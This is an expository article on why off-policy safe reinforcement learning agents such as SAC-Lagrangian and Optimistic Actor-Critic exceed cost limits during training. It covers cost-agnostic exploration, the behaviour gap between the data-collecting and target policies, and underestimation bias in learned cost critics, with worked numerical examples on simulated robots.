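# Constraint violations during training in off-policy safe reinforcement learning

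## Cumulative cost limits and how off-policy agents learn

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The surroundings then move to a new state and the cycle repeats. Over many cycles, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state, to increase the total reward. In a common form of safe reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a cost at every step, a number that measures harm or risk, and the accumulated cost must stay below a limit.

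When an agent learns outside a simulator, the limit has to hold during training too. A car that learns in real traffic can cause a collision on its first day, and a careful final policy does not undo it. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) therefore apply one limit to both data collection and testing. They write that off-policy agents, which learn from stored experience, need fewer interactions with the world than agents that learn only from fresh experience, but often exceed the limit while they collect data.

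### Reward, cost and the constraint

The Ant, for example, is a simulated four-legged robot whose task is to run. An episode is one run from a starting position, cut off after 1,000 steps. At each step, the robot earns more reward the faster it moves, but it incurs a cost of 1 if its speed exceeds about 2.62 and 0 otherwise. A cost limit of 25 per episode therefore lets the robot exceed that speed in 2.5% of its steps.

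Reward and cost conflict directly in this task. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, trained the Ant with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. The Ant earned a reward of about 5,900 per episode and incurred a cost of 944, so it was speeding almost all the time. With a version of PPO that penalizes cost, the reward was about 3,200 and the cost about 5.

Such a problem is formally called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to the next, a reward r, a non-negative cost c, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the cost limit d. Rewards and costs k steps ahead are weighted by γ^k, so at γ = 0.99 a violation 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

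Two functions describe the future under a policy. Q_r(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards after the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. Q_c(s, a) is the same sum for costs. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the task of the agent as

maximise E[Q_r(s, a)] subject to E[Q_c(s, a)] ≤ d,

where E is an average over the states that the policy visits and the actions that it takes there.

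The constraint limits only the average number of violations per episode. A robot with no violations in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth averages 25 per episode, so it meets a limit of 25, and the CMDP does not count the tenth episode as a failure. Requiring every episode to stay at or below 25, or the worst tenth of episodes to stay within bounds, would be a different and stricter problem.

### Learning from stored experience

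During training, the target policy is the one that the agent is learning and that its developers will eventually deploy, while the behaviour policy chooses the actions used to collect data. In on-policy learning they are the same. The agent runs its current policy, uses the results to improve it, and then needs fresh data because the old data came from the policy before the update. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) cite this need for new samples at nearly every update as one cause of the inefficiency of deep reinforcement learning. For example, the on-policy algorithms for single robots in the library of Ji and colleagues use training batches of 20,000 steps.

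An off-policy agent stores every step in a replay buffer, recording the state, action, reward, cost and next state. For each update, it draws a random batch from the buffer. In Li and colleagues' experiments on navigation tasks, the buffer holds a million steps, equivalent to 2,500 full episodes, and each batch contains 256 steps. Most of those records come from earlier versions of the policy.

It is not obvious that records of an old policy can teach anything about a new one. The reason they can lies in how the agent learns Q_c. A neural network, the cost critic, predicts Q_c for any state and action. For a stored step with cost c and next state s′, training pulls the prediction for (s, a) towards

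c + γ Q_c(s′, a′),

where a′ is an action that the current target policy would take in s′. The cost c and the next state s′ are facts about the robot's mechanics. They follow from the state and the action, whichever policy picked the action. Only a′ depends on the policy, and the agent draws it afresh at every update. Suppose the buffer holds a step from early in training in which the Ant lunged forward and broke the speed threshold. If the target policy has since learned to brake after a lunge, the critic combines the old fact (a cost of 1) with the new prospect (little cost to follow). A reward critic learns Q_r in the same way.

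An off-policy agent can learn from a past violation repeatedly without committing it again, so reusing data can make training safer. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) defines sample efficiency for this field as reaching a given reward with as few interactions and as little violation cost as possible. The paper's off-policy algorithm reached the same reward as on-policy baselines with between a hundredth and a thousandth of the cumulative violations. However, simpler off-policy algorithms in the same experiments ended training with poorer compliance than the on-policy ones.

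A weakness of this method is that the critic has to predict the cost of actions that the target policy now favours, and the buffer may contain few examples of them. A common way to detect such gaps is to train a set of critics in parallel, called an ensemble. Wu and colleagues give all their cost critics the same architecture and data, varying only the random initial weights. The critics converge on similar predictions where data are plentiful, but their predictions vary more where data are scarce because they still depend on the initial weights. The standard deviation across the ensemble then serves as a measure of uncertainty from lack of data. For example, five critics might predict costs between 2.4 and 2.6 for a familiar trot, but between 0.5 and 9 for an untried gallop.

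### Soft actor-critic and its Lagrangian version

Most of the off-policy agents discussed here build on soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic*. The actor is the policy network. The method is called "soft" because the agent maximises the reward plus α times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how random its choices are. The weight α is called the temperature. A high temperature keeps the agent trying varied actions, and as α approaches zero, the objective approaches the ordinary one of maximising reward alone.

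For each state, the policy network outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution over actions. The agent samples its action from this distribution, which is how plain SAC explores. For the Ant, an action is eight torques, one per leg joint, so the mean is a vector of eight numbers and the covariance sets how much the sampled torques vary around it.

In the later version of the algorithm, training alternates between acting and updating:

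1. The agent samples an action from the policy, takes it, and stores the result in the replay buffer.
2. It draws a batch from the buffer and updates two reward critics. It relies on the lower of their two predictions, to counter a tendency towards optimism.
3. It shifts the policy towards actions with a higher predicted value.
4. It adjusts the temperature so that the average entropy stays near a preset level.

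Haarnoja and colleagues used this procedure to teach a real four-legged robot to walk from 160,000 steps of experience, about two hours. They note that an untrained policy can make the robot fall, and that too many falls damage it.

SAC in this form has no notion of cost. The usual way to add one is a Lagrange multiplier λ, an adjustable weight that turns the constraint into a penalty. The policy then maximises the average of

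Q_r(s, a) − λ(Q_c(s, a) − d).

The multiplier acts as a price. At λ = 2, an action that adds one unit of expected discounted cost is worth taking only if it brings more than two units of expected reward. At λ = 0 the agent is back to plain SAC. Since nobody knows the right price in advance, the agent searches for it by alternating two updates. It improves the policy at the current λ, and then it moves λ by a small step in proportion to the gap between estimated cost and limit:

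λ ← max(0, λ + η(average Q_c − d)),

where η is a learning rate. If the estimated cost is above the limit, the price rises and the next policy update puts more weight on slowing down. If it is below, the price falls, at the lowest to zero. Ideally the process settles where the policy uses up its allowance and no more. In practice λ moves according to the cost critic's estimate, and an estimate on the wrong side of d sends it in the wrong direction, as Wu and colleagues point out.

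SAC with a cost critic and this multiplier is called SAC-Lagrangian, or SAC-Lag. It extends SAC naturally, because SAC already tunes its temperature by the same technique, with a minimum entropy as the constraint. An appendix to *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) treats both the temperature and the cost weight as multipliers, and notes that the original form limited cost at every step before others extended it to the expected total. In an early application to a physical robot, *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020) trained a legged robot with standard SAC updates and, after every step, also updated a safety critic and λ to reduce falls. SAC-Lag has since become the baseline for most newer off-policy methods.

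### Converting an episode limit into a limit on Q_c

People state cost limits per episode: 25 violations in 1,000 steps. An on-policy agent can compare that number with the cost that it has just measured. The multiplier of an off-policy agent responds to Q_c, which is a discounted sum and therefore on a smaller scale. Comparing Q_c with 25 directly would make the limit far too loose. Liu and colleagues convert the limit with the formula

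d = d_episode (1 − γ^T) / (T(1 − γ)),

where d_episode is the limit per episode and T the number of steps in it. The formula follows in two moves from the assumption that a violation is equally likely at every step. The allowance per step is then d_episode/T, and the discount weights over an episode, 1 + γ + γ² and so on, add up to (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). Multiplying the two gives d.

Li and colleagues use the conversion for all their off-policy agents, and their settings provide two worked cases. For the running robots, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99. The allowance is 25/1,000 = 0.025 per step, the weights add up to almost exactly 100, and d is about 2.5. For navigation tasks, T = 400, γ = 0.975 and the limit is 10 per episode. The allowance is again 0.025 per step, but the weights add up to only 40, so d is about 1.0. Both limits permit violations in 2.5% of steps, and the difference between 2.5 and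 1.0 reflects only how far ahead the critic looks. (The figure of 25 for running robots comes from the appendix of the paper. The main text gives 5, which would convert to 0.5.)

The assumption of evenly spread violations can fail. If an Ant commits exactly 25 violations per episode, all in the last 25 steps, its Q_c averaged over the episode's 1,000 states is about 2.5, which matches the converted limit. If the same 25 violations fall in the first 25 steps, the average is about 0.3, because nearly all the states come after the last violation. The undiscounted cost is the same in both cases, but the second robot appears to have most of its allowance left. An agent can therefore satisfy the converted constraint exactly and still exceed the episode limit.

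### The two standard families of test tasks

Most of the evidence on training violations comes from simulated robots in Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of tasks that Ji and colleagues built as a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. Two of its several task families dominate the literature.

The velocity tasks are variations on the running example. The robots include the Ant, a one-legged Hopper, a two-legged Walker2d and a Humanoid, each with its own speed threshold. Speed means absolute forward velocity for robots that move along a line, and speed in any direction, including sideways, for those that move on a plane. The course has no obstacles. The agent receives an informative reward and a clear cost signal at every step, so it can quickly learn which movements trigger the cost.

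In the navigation tasks, a robot has to reach a target or move an object while avoiding dangers. The simplest robot, Point, can turn and drive forwards or backwards. Car has two separately driven wheels and is harder to steer. In Goal tasks the robot drives to a marked spot, and a new spot appears elsewhere when it arrives. In Button tasks it must touch whichever of several buttons is highlighted, and in Push tasks it must move a box to a target. The dangers are hazards (areas the robot should not enter), fragile vases, pillars, and moving objects called gremlins. Costs are rare and tend to come in clusters, when the robot crosses a hazard or runs into something. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes a cost in Goal tasks that grows with how deep the robot has gone into a hazard. A cost critic has much less to learn from in these tasks than in the velocity family.

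Results from different papers are not always comparable. To speed up training, Liu and colleagues lengthened the simulated time per step in their navigation tasks and shortened the episodes. Li and colleagues did the same, making each step 2.5 times its original length, so their episodes have 400 steps and a cost limit of 10, instead of the original 1,000 steps and limit of 25.

### Splitting the excess into two parts

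When an agent exceeds its limit during training, the excess has two possible origins. Either the behaviour policy is more dangerous than the target policy, or the target policy is itself over the limit. Writing C for the expected cost per episode, the two add up exactly:

C(behaviour) − d_episode = [C(behaviour) − C(target)] + [C(target) − d_episode].

The amount by which the data-collecting policy exceeds the cost limit is the sum of two terms. The behaviour gap is that policy's cost minus the target policy's cost, and the target excess is the target policy's cost minus the limit. For example, if the Ant's target policy has a cost of 32 per episode at some point in training, the data-collecting policy has a cost of 45, and the limit is 25, then the total excess is 20, of which 13 is behaviour gap and 7 is target excess.

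Either term can be negative, so one can hide the other. If the target policy has a cost of 15 and the behaviour policy a cost of 30, the agent breaks its limit in a typical training episode, while a test of the target policy shows a comfortable margin. Studies cannot reveal this if they report only the test cost, which is measured by running the target policy in separate evaluation episodes. The training cost, measured in the episodes that collect data, reflects safety during learning. Where a study reports both, the difference between them estimates the behaviour gap. Even plain SAC can have a behaviour gap, because it samples its actions during training, while Haarnoja and colleagues evaluate it using only the mean action. An Ant that stays just below the speed threshold when it takes the mean action will sometimes exceed it when its actions are sampled.

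On-policy methods have no behaviour gap, because the policy that collects the data is the policy being trained. That policy can still exceed the limit, although Li and colleagues write that on-policy methods satisfy it naturally during data collection. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attribute violations during training to multipliers that overshoot and oscillate, and Ji and colleagues observed on-policy Lagrangian agents swinging back and forth across the limit.

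For an off-policy agent, exploration that ignores cost contributes to the behaviour gap, while cost estimates that are too low and a multiplier that reacts late contribute to the target excess. Although the two terms can be separated arithmetically, their causes are harder to separate. The behaviour policy decides which states and actions enter the replay buffer, the cost critic learns from that buffer, and the critic's estimates influence both λ and the target policy. A change in how the agent explores can therefore alter the target excess thousands of steps later.

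## How exploration that ignores cost raises the cost of collecting data

An off-policy agent has to try actions that its target policy would rarely choose, because its critics learn only from actions in the replay buffer. Most rules for picking these actions come from research on tasks with a reward and no cost. Li and colleagues call exploration cost-agnostic when an agent follows such a rule and ignores the likely cost of its actions. Agents built on SAC explore this way when they act at random at the start of training, add noise to the policy's mean action, or favour actions that might bring a high reward, each of which can open a behaviour gap.

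### From single actions to whole episodes

Exploration changes single actions, whereas the cost limit applies to an episode. The cost advantage links the two:

A_c(s, a) = Q_c(s, a) − V_c(s),

where V_c(s) is the average of Q_c over the actions that the target policy would take in state s. If an action has a cost advantage of 0.3, taking it once and then returning to the target policy adds 0.3 to the expected discounted cost. A negative advantage means that the action saves cost.

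Let J_c be the expected discounted cost of a policy from the start of an episode. The performance difference identity then says that

J_c(behaviour) − J_c(target) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_c(s, a)].

A_c is defined for the target policy, but E averages over the states that the behaviour policy visits and the actions it takes there, discounting later steps. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2002 proof of the identity by Kakade and Langford. The identity holds for any two policies, including a target policy and the exploratory version of it that collects the data. Researchers mostly use it to compare a policy with its next update, as Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) do for both reward and cost in *CSPO*.

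To see why it holds, suppose an agent follows the behaviour policy for the first t steps and the target policy afterwards. Letting the behaviour policy choose one more action changes the expected cost by γ^t times the average advantage of that action. Doing this at every step turns the target policy into the behaviour policy, so the changes add up to the difference in expected cost between the two. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the sum of the discount weights γ^t.

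At γ = 0.99 the factor is 100, so small advantages matter. If the Ant's exploratory actions have an average cost advantage of only 0.01, the discounted cost rises by 1.0, compared with a converted limit of 2.5. If the extra cost is spread evenly, it adds 0.01 per step, or about 10 violations in a 1,000-step episode, where the limit is 25. Training episodes would then have a cost of about 35 when the target policy is exactly at the limit.

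The average should cover the states that the behaviour policy reaches. A hard push may be harmless when the Ant is nearly at rest but incur a cost when it is close to the speed threshold, and an Ant that explores by pushing harder spends more time near that threshold. Measuring the same advantages in the states that the target policy visits would leave out the effect of this extra time. Achiam and colleagues bound the error of this approximation by a term that grows with the divergence between the two policies' action distributions, so the approximation is trustworthy only when the policies act almost alike.

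### Random actions before learning starts

Many implementations of SAC begin by choosing actions at random. In the version that OpenAI's *Spinning Up* documentation describes, the agent samples uniformly from all valid actions for a fixed number of steps before it starts sampling from its policy. This is meant to explore more widely than an untrained policy would.

How much harm the warm-up does depends on the task. An Ant with random torques in its legs mostly thrashes about and is unlikely to run faster than 2.62, so in the velocity tasks the warm-up may well be the least harmful part of training. A robot among hazards or a car in traffic can do damage without any skill. In the settings of Li and colleagues, the initial phase lasts 5,000 steps for navigation, or twelve and a half full episodes, and 5,120 steps for a set of driving tasks. They leave those 5,120 steps out when they count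 collisions and departures from the road during driving. The omitted steps are only 1% of the data, but the car drives worst during them, and on a real road those collisions would matter as much as later ones.

Considering cost when choosing actions would not help much at this stage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even their own cost-constrained exploration does not control the cost of data collection effectively while the critics lack data. Before the first violations, the buffer contains nothing from which a cost critic could learn to predict them, so any protection has to come from outside the learning process. However, the warm-up ends after a fixed number of steps, so it cannot explain violations that continue for the rest of training.

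### Noise around the mean action

After the warm-up, SAC samples actions on either side of the policy's mean "with no preference towards maximising reward or minimising cost", as McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) write in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. To first order, the effects of the two sides on cost cancel out. If a small push forward adds some cost, an equally small and equally likely push backward reduces it by the same amount.

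They stop cancelling when Q_c is curved. Write μ for the mean action, Σ for the covariance of the noise and H for the matrix of second derivatives of Q_c with respect to the action. For small noise,

E[Q_c(s, a)] ≈ Q_c(s, μ) + ½ tr(ΣH),

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If Q_c curves upward, the pushes that add cost add more than the opposite pushes save, and noise makes the behaviour policy more costly than its mean action. If Q_c curves downward, noise lowers the cost.

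With a speed threshold, exploration noise can either raise or lower the expected cost. Suppose the mean action would keep the Ant at a speed of 2.52, which is 0.1 below the threshold, and sampling makes the speed vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean action alone would never incur a cost, but with noise the Ant exceeds the threshold in about 16% of its steps, or 160 times per episode, when the limit allows 25. Reducing the share to 2.5% would require a mean speed of roughly 2.42, about two standard deviations below the threshold. At a mean speed of 2.72, noise lowers the cost because the Ant exceeds the threshold in 84% of its steps instead of all of them. Well-trained agents tend to operate just below the threshold, where the reward is highest within the limit. The expected cost curves upward there, so noise raises it.

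SAC's entropy bonus determines how wide the noise is. For a single action dimension, let κ be the downward curvature of the penalised value Q_r − λQ_c around its peak. Noise with variance σ² lowers the expected value by ½κσ², while the entropy bonus grows with ½α log σ². The sum is largest at σ² = α/κ. Cost therefore has some effect on the noise. Where cost curves steeply upward and λ is high, κ is large and the policy narrows.

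SAC tunes the entropy weight α to hold the average entropy steady, so if the policy narrows in dangerous states, α rises and the noise widens elsewhere. The agent can only move the noise between states. Haarnoja and colleagues note that the policy with the highest reward in an ordinary task is deterministic, so they expect the entropy to stay at its required minimum. If that minimum is fixed, the noise and its cost continue throughout training.

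### Optimism about reward

SAC's noise also explores inefficiently, and the best-known remedy is riskier. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) describes two weaknesses of agents such as SAC. Because SAC relies on the lower of two reward predictions, its policy can settle on a false peak in that pessimistic estimate, narrow around it, and stop sampling the actions that would expose the error. And because Gaussian noise is symmetric, many samples fall on the side that earlier versions of the policy have already explored.

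Their algorithm, Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), keeps the target policy as it is and adds a separate exploration policy, which only collects data. It starts from an optimistic estimate of the reward value. With two reward critics Q₁ and Q₂, the mean prediction is (Q₁ + Q₂)/2, the standard deviation is |Q₁ − Q₂|/2, and the upper bound is

Q_UB = mean + β × standard deviation.

Setting β = 1 gives the higher of the two predictions, and β = −1 gives the lower one, which SAC uses. Ciosek and colleagues tuned β to 4.66, which gives an upper bound of about 111 for an action with predictions of 100 and 104. The rule therefore favours actions that are promising or on which the critics disagree, and most of all those that are both.

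The agent does not search for the best action under this bound, since the estimate could be badly wrong far from familiar actions. Instead it computes g_r, the gradient of Q_UB at the target policy's mean action μ_T, and treats the bound as a straight slope in that direction. It then moves the mean as far up the slope as a limit allows. The limit applies to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which must not exceed a constant δ. The best choice leaves the covariance Σ unchanged, because changing it would use up some of the permitted divergence and gain nothing on a straight slope. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the divergence depends only on the distance between their means, and the problem becomes

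maximise g_rᵀ(μ_E − μ_T) subject to ½(μ_E − μ_T)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_E − μ_T) ≤ δ.

The permitted means form an ellipsoid around μ_T. A linear function reaches its maximum on the edge of an ellipsoid, and setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives the point:

μ_E = μ_T + √(2δ) · Σg_r / ‖g_r‖_Σ, with ‖g_r‖_Σ = √(g_rᵀΣg_r).

At every step the agent recomputes this mean, samples an action around it and stores the outcome in the replay buffer. In one dimension, the formula simply shifts the mean by √(2δ) standard deviations in the direction predicted to yield more reward.

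Ciosek and colleagues tuned √(2δ) automatically on four simulated robots, judging each value by average performance over the first 250,000 steps. The tuning chose 6.86, or 3.69 for a version with four training updates per step. On the Humanoid, which they had left out of the tuning, the version with four updates earned a reward of 5,033 at the end of training, compared with 4,586 for SAC with the same number of updates. None of these tasks had a cost, so the tuning penalized a large shift only if it lowered the reward.

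### How the shift changes expected cost

In a task with a cost, let g_c be the gradient of Q_c at the same mean action. To first order, the shift changes the expected cost by the gradient times the distance moved:

ΔQ_c ≈ g_cᵀ(μ_E − μ_T) = √(2δ) · ⟨g_c, g_r⟩_Σ / ‖g_r‖_Σ,

where ⟨g_c, g_r⟩_Σ stands for g_cᵀΣg_r, an inner product that gives more weight to the directions in which the policy varies more. If the two gradients point the same way, exploring for reward raises the cost. If they are at right angles, the cost stays about the same, and if they point in opposite directions, exploration makes data collection safer. For an Ant that earns reward by running and incurs cost by running too fast, they tend to point the same way. For a robot in open space between hazards, the direction of the target may have little to do with the direction of danger.

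Because both policies have the same covariance, ΔQ_c is also, to first order, the average cost advantage of the exploratory actions in that state, so we can substitute it directly into the performance difference identity. Suppose the torque in one of the Ant's joints has a standard deviation of 0.1, and each extra unit of torque adds 0.1 to Q_c. An upward shift of one standard deviation then raises Q_c by 0.01. If this increase is typical of the states the Ant visits, it produces the 10 extra violations per episode calculated above.

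The length of the shift does not depend on the size of the reward gradient. The agent moves the mean by the full √(2δ) standard deviations even if the predicted gain in reward is tiny, so it may incur a large cost for little extra reward.

Agents with a Lagrange multiplier are especially vulnerable to exploration that ignores cost. The policy update moves the mean action until the penalised value Q_r − λQ_c stops improving, at which point the gradient of Q_r equals λ times the gradient of Q_c. So when training has settled and λ is above zero, reward and cost increase in exactly the same direction. In a task without a cost, the gradient of Q_r would be about zero by then, but here it remains and is offset only by the penalty. An exploration rule that follows reward alone leaves out the penalty, so it pushes the agent over the limit in the direction that raises cost fastest. The alignment is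 exact only if the upper bound used for exploration slopes in the same direction as the estimate that trained the policy. With a β of 4.66, disagreement between the reward critics can change the direction of the shift.

The first-order formula is only a rough guide for a shift as large as OAC's. At 6.86 standard deviations, it gives about 69 extra violations per episode in the torque example, but curvature can matter more than slope over that distance. In one dimension with constant curvature, the shift's curvature term is 2δ times that of the sampling noise, or 47 times at the tuned value of δ. The true effect depends on the shape of Q_c between the two means and on the physical limits of the action.

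Ciosek and colleagues argue that the KL limit makes catastrophically bad actions less likely, and that OAC differs little from SAC in how far its behaviour departs from the policy it evaluates. But the limit is weak protection against cost, because it allows the means of the two Gaussians to lie 6.86 standard deviations apart, where they barely overlap, and it treats a shift towards danger the same as a shift away from it. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021), which considers only reward, drops the KL limit so that the agent can try more informative actions, and corrects the policy update for the resulting mismatch in the data. Dropping the KL limit is reasonable when a bad action only reduces reward, but when cost is also constrained, it removes the only bound on how far exploration can stray.

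### Why the usual updates leave the gap in place

The multiplier λ does not correct this excess, because it responds to the average Q_c of the target policy. The critic estimates that policy's cost because its training target uses the policy's next action a′, even where the agent took a very different exploratory action. Ciosek and colleagues present this separation as a strength of OAC, because the upper bound can affect the critics only through the choice of data in the buffer, so optimism does not inflate the value estimates. Under a cost constraint, the same separation leaves the cost of exploring out of the update that is supposed to control it.

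In the earlier example, the target policy has a discounted cost of 2.5, exactly at its limit, and exploration adds 1.0. The critic's estimate is 2.5, so λ does not change. The agent therefore keeps collecting data at a cost of 35 per episode, even though every estimate is correct and every update is on time.

Sampling noise is different because it is part of the target policy. SAC samples a′ with this noise, so Q_c includes the noise's cost and λ can respond to it. An Ant that aims for a speed of 2.52 and exceeds the threshold in 16% of its steps would appear to be over the limit, and a rising λ would slow it towards 2.42. However, developers usually evaluate and deploy the mean action. The slowed Ant would then have a test cost of zero, while its training cost was at the limit of 25. This gap does not harm compliance, but it makes the deployed policy slower than necessary.

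Some of the cost of an optimistic shift can also affect λ through the states in the buffer. If exploration often leaves the Ant moving too fast, the buffer fills with states in which even the target policy needs several costly steps to slow down. The average Q_c over those states is higher, so λ rises. The cost of the exploratory actions themselves never enters this average, because the agent replaces them with actions from the target policy before computing it.

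An agent could instead adjust λ according to the cost of its actual episodes. OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, does this in its version of SAC-Lag. After a warm-up period, it updates λ from the logged episode cost instead of the critic's estimate. If the logged episodes are the ones that collect data, the update reflects the behaviour gap. However, λ still acts only on the target policy, while δ and the reward gradient determine the shift. With a constant gap of 10 and a limit of 25, the target policy's cost would have to fall to 15 before the training episodes complied. The agent would meet its limit by making the policy it is meant to deploy more conservative, while its exploration would still ignore cost.

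### What costly data are worth

Violations during exploration also provide information. A cost critic that wrongly predicts that galloping is safe will keep doing so until the buffer contains some galloping. Ciosek and colleagues argue similarly about reward that when an estimate has a false peak, actions far from the peak correct it quickly. By the same reasoning, an agent that explores more dangerously now may later have a more accurate cost critic, and so a target policy that stays within its limit. Exploration would then widen the behaviour gap but reduce the target excess, so their total could rise or fall.

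Too much caution can also leave a cost critic's estimates wrong. McCarthy and colleagues trained an agent that guards against its worst outcomes in a maze with two routes to the goal. The short route had a rare but heavy cost, and the long route had a moderate, fixed cost. Only the long route met the agent's safety requirement, yet the agent failed to settle on it in four of ten runs, and in seven of ten when the heavy cost was rarer. They attribute the failure to cautious exploration and an overestimate of the long route's cost, which more experience of that route would have corrected.

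The argument justifies some exploration that incurs cost, but it does not justify the OAC rule. OAC shifts exploration toward actions on which the reward critics disagree, so it provides useful data for the cost critic only when the cost of those actions is also uncertain. The agent can also replay each violation, so it does not need many of the same kind to learn from them. As the cost critic learns, each further violation of that kind adds less information but incurs the same cost. Yet the length of OAC's shift is always √(2δ) standard deviations of the policy, even when the critics agree perfectly. Two later methods, ORAC by McCarthy and colleagues and COX-Q by Li and colleagues, therefore include cost in the direction of the shift and vary its length during training.

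## Why learned estimates of future cost come out too low

The target policy can exceed the limit even when exploration adds no cost. Suppose the cost critic predicts an average Q_c of 2.5 for the Ant, which equals the converted limit, while the true value is 4. The Ant then commits about 40 violations per episode instead of 25, but λ does not change. Underestimates like this are more common than overestimates for the actions the policy takes, because training moves the policy towards actions with a low predicted cost, including some whose cost the critic has underestimated.

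### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this effect for reward in Q-learning, where the agent values a state by the highest estimate among the available actions. If each estimate is right on average but contains random error, the highest one is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate, so the value of the state comes out too high.

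For cost, the same argument works in the opposite direction, as Wu and colleagues point out. If a policy picks the action with the lowest predicted cost, and each prediction contains an error ε_a that averages zero, then

E[min_a (Q_c(s, a) + ε_a)] ≤ min_a Q_c(s, a).

Suppose two actions in a state have the same true cost, and the critic's error for each is independently +0.05 or −0.05 with equal probability. With probability 1/4, both errors are +0.05, and the lower estimate is 0.05 too high. Otherwise, at least one error is −0.05, and the lower estimate is 0.05 too low. The lower estimate's average error is therefore (0.05 − 3 × 0.05)/4 = −0.025, although each action's estimate is unbiased.

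The size of the bias depends on how the errors are distributed and on the number of actions. Thrun and Schwartz calculate that if the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε and all n actions are equally good, the bias is ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) before discounting. At ε = 0.05, that is about 0.017 for two actions and 0.033 for five. The bias disappears when the best action is better than every other by more than 2ε, because errors then can't change which action is chosen. The Ant's torques vary continuously, and a small change in torque usually has little effect on future cost, so its actions are often close to equal.

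A neural network also tends to make similar errors for similar actions, and an error that all actions share cannot affect the choice between them. However, errors can cause a bias without being independent. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if the errors for m equally good actions add up to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is at least √(C/(m − 1)) too high, whatever the source of the errors. By symmetry, the lowest cost estimate is too low by at least the same amount. For two actions with errors of 0.05 in opposite directions, the bias is 0.05, twice as large as with independent errors.

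### Why following a gradient has the same effect

SAC-Lag's policy network takes small steps along the critics' gradients instead of comparing all actions to find the one with the lowest cost. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves that such steps are enough to produce the bias in reward estimates. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) transfers the proof to cost.

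Imagine two small updates of equal length from the same policy. One follows the gradient of the critic's estimate and leads to policy A, which the agent adopts. The other follows the gradient of the true cost, which the agent does not know, and leads to policy B. Averaged over states,

estimate(A) ≤ estimate(B) ≤ true(B) ≤ true(A).

The first inequality holds because A follows the steepest descent of the critic's cost estimate, and the last holds because B follows the steepest descent of the true cost. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not, on average, overestimate the cost of B. Under that assumption, the critic's estimate for the policy the agent adopts is at or below that policy's true cost. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the effect of one update may be tiny but can build up over many.

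Both versions of the argument assume that the policy minimises cost, whereas SAC-Lag maximises Q_r − λQ_c. At λ = 0, the policy ignores the cost critic, so it does not favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates. At a positive λ, errors in reward and cost both influence the choice. Suppose they are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_r and σ_c, and the actions have equal true penalised values. The bias in cost is then a fraction

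λσ_c / √(σ_r² + λ²σ_c²)

of what it would be under pure cost minimisation. With σ_r = σ_c, the fraction is 71% at λ = 1 and 95% at λ = 3. The more weight the agent puts on cost, the more strongly it selects for errors in the cost critic.

### How the error accumulates

The cost critic's training target includes its own discounted prediction for the next state, a practice called bootstrapping. If that prediction is too low, so is the target, and the error passes back to earlier states.

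Suppose every state offers two equally costly actions with independent errors of ±0.05, and the policy always takes the one that looks cheaper. Let B be the average bias that the critic has already learned. The lower estimate in the next state is then off by B − 0.025, and the new target by γ(B − 0.025). Starting from B = 0 at γ = 0.99, the bias is about −0.025 after one round of updates, −0.049 after two and −1.57 after a hundred. It stops changing when

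B = γ(B − 0.025), which gives B = −0.025γ/(1 − γ) ≈ −2.5.

An underestimate of 2.5 is as large as the Ant's limit when that limit is converted to a discounted cost. The critic would predict 2.5 for a policy with a true discounted cost of 5, so the Ant would appear to comply while committing 50 violations per episode.

A shorter horizon does not help if the error per step stays the same. At the γ of 0.975 that Li and colleagues use for navigation, the bias would settle near −1.0, again as large as the whole converted limit. The size of the bias relative to the limit depends on how much bias each step adds compared with the 0.025 of cost it is allowed.

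Fujimoto and colleagues give a more general formula that does not depend on where the errors come from. After training, the critic's prediction for a step still differs from its target by some residual δ. If δ is the amount by which the prediction falls short, then

predicted Q_c = true Q_c − expected discounted sum of δ over all future steps.

Residuals of mixed sign largely cancel as they accumulate, but residuals that average 0.025 add up to 2.5 at γ = 0.99.

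The worked example simplifies in several ways. It treats all actions as equally costly in every state, which real actions are not. It also lets the policy pick the action with the lowest estimate in each state separately. A real policy network cannot do this because it uses the same weights for all states, and SAC samples a′ around the mean instead of always choosing the action with the lowest estimate. Finally, the example assumes that fresh errors of the same size appear in every round. In practice, the errors should shrink as the critic sees more data, and an agent that takes an action with an underestimated cost records the real cost. The figure of −2.5 therefore shows how much a small error can grow, but does not predict the error for any particular agent.

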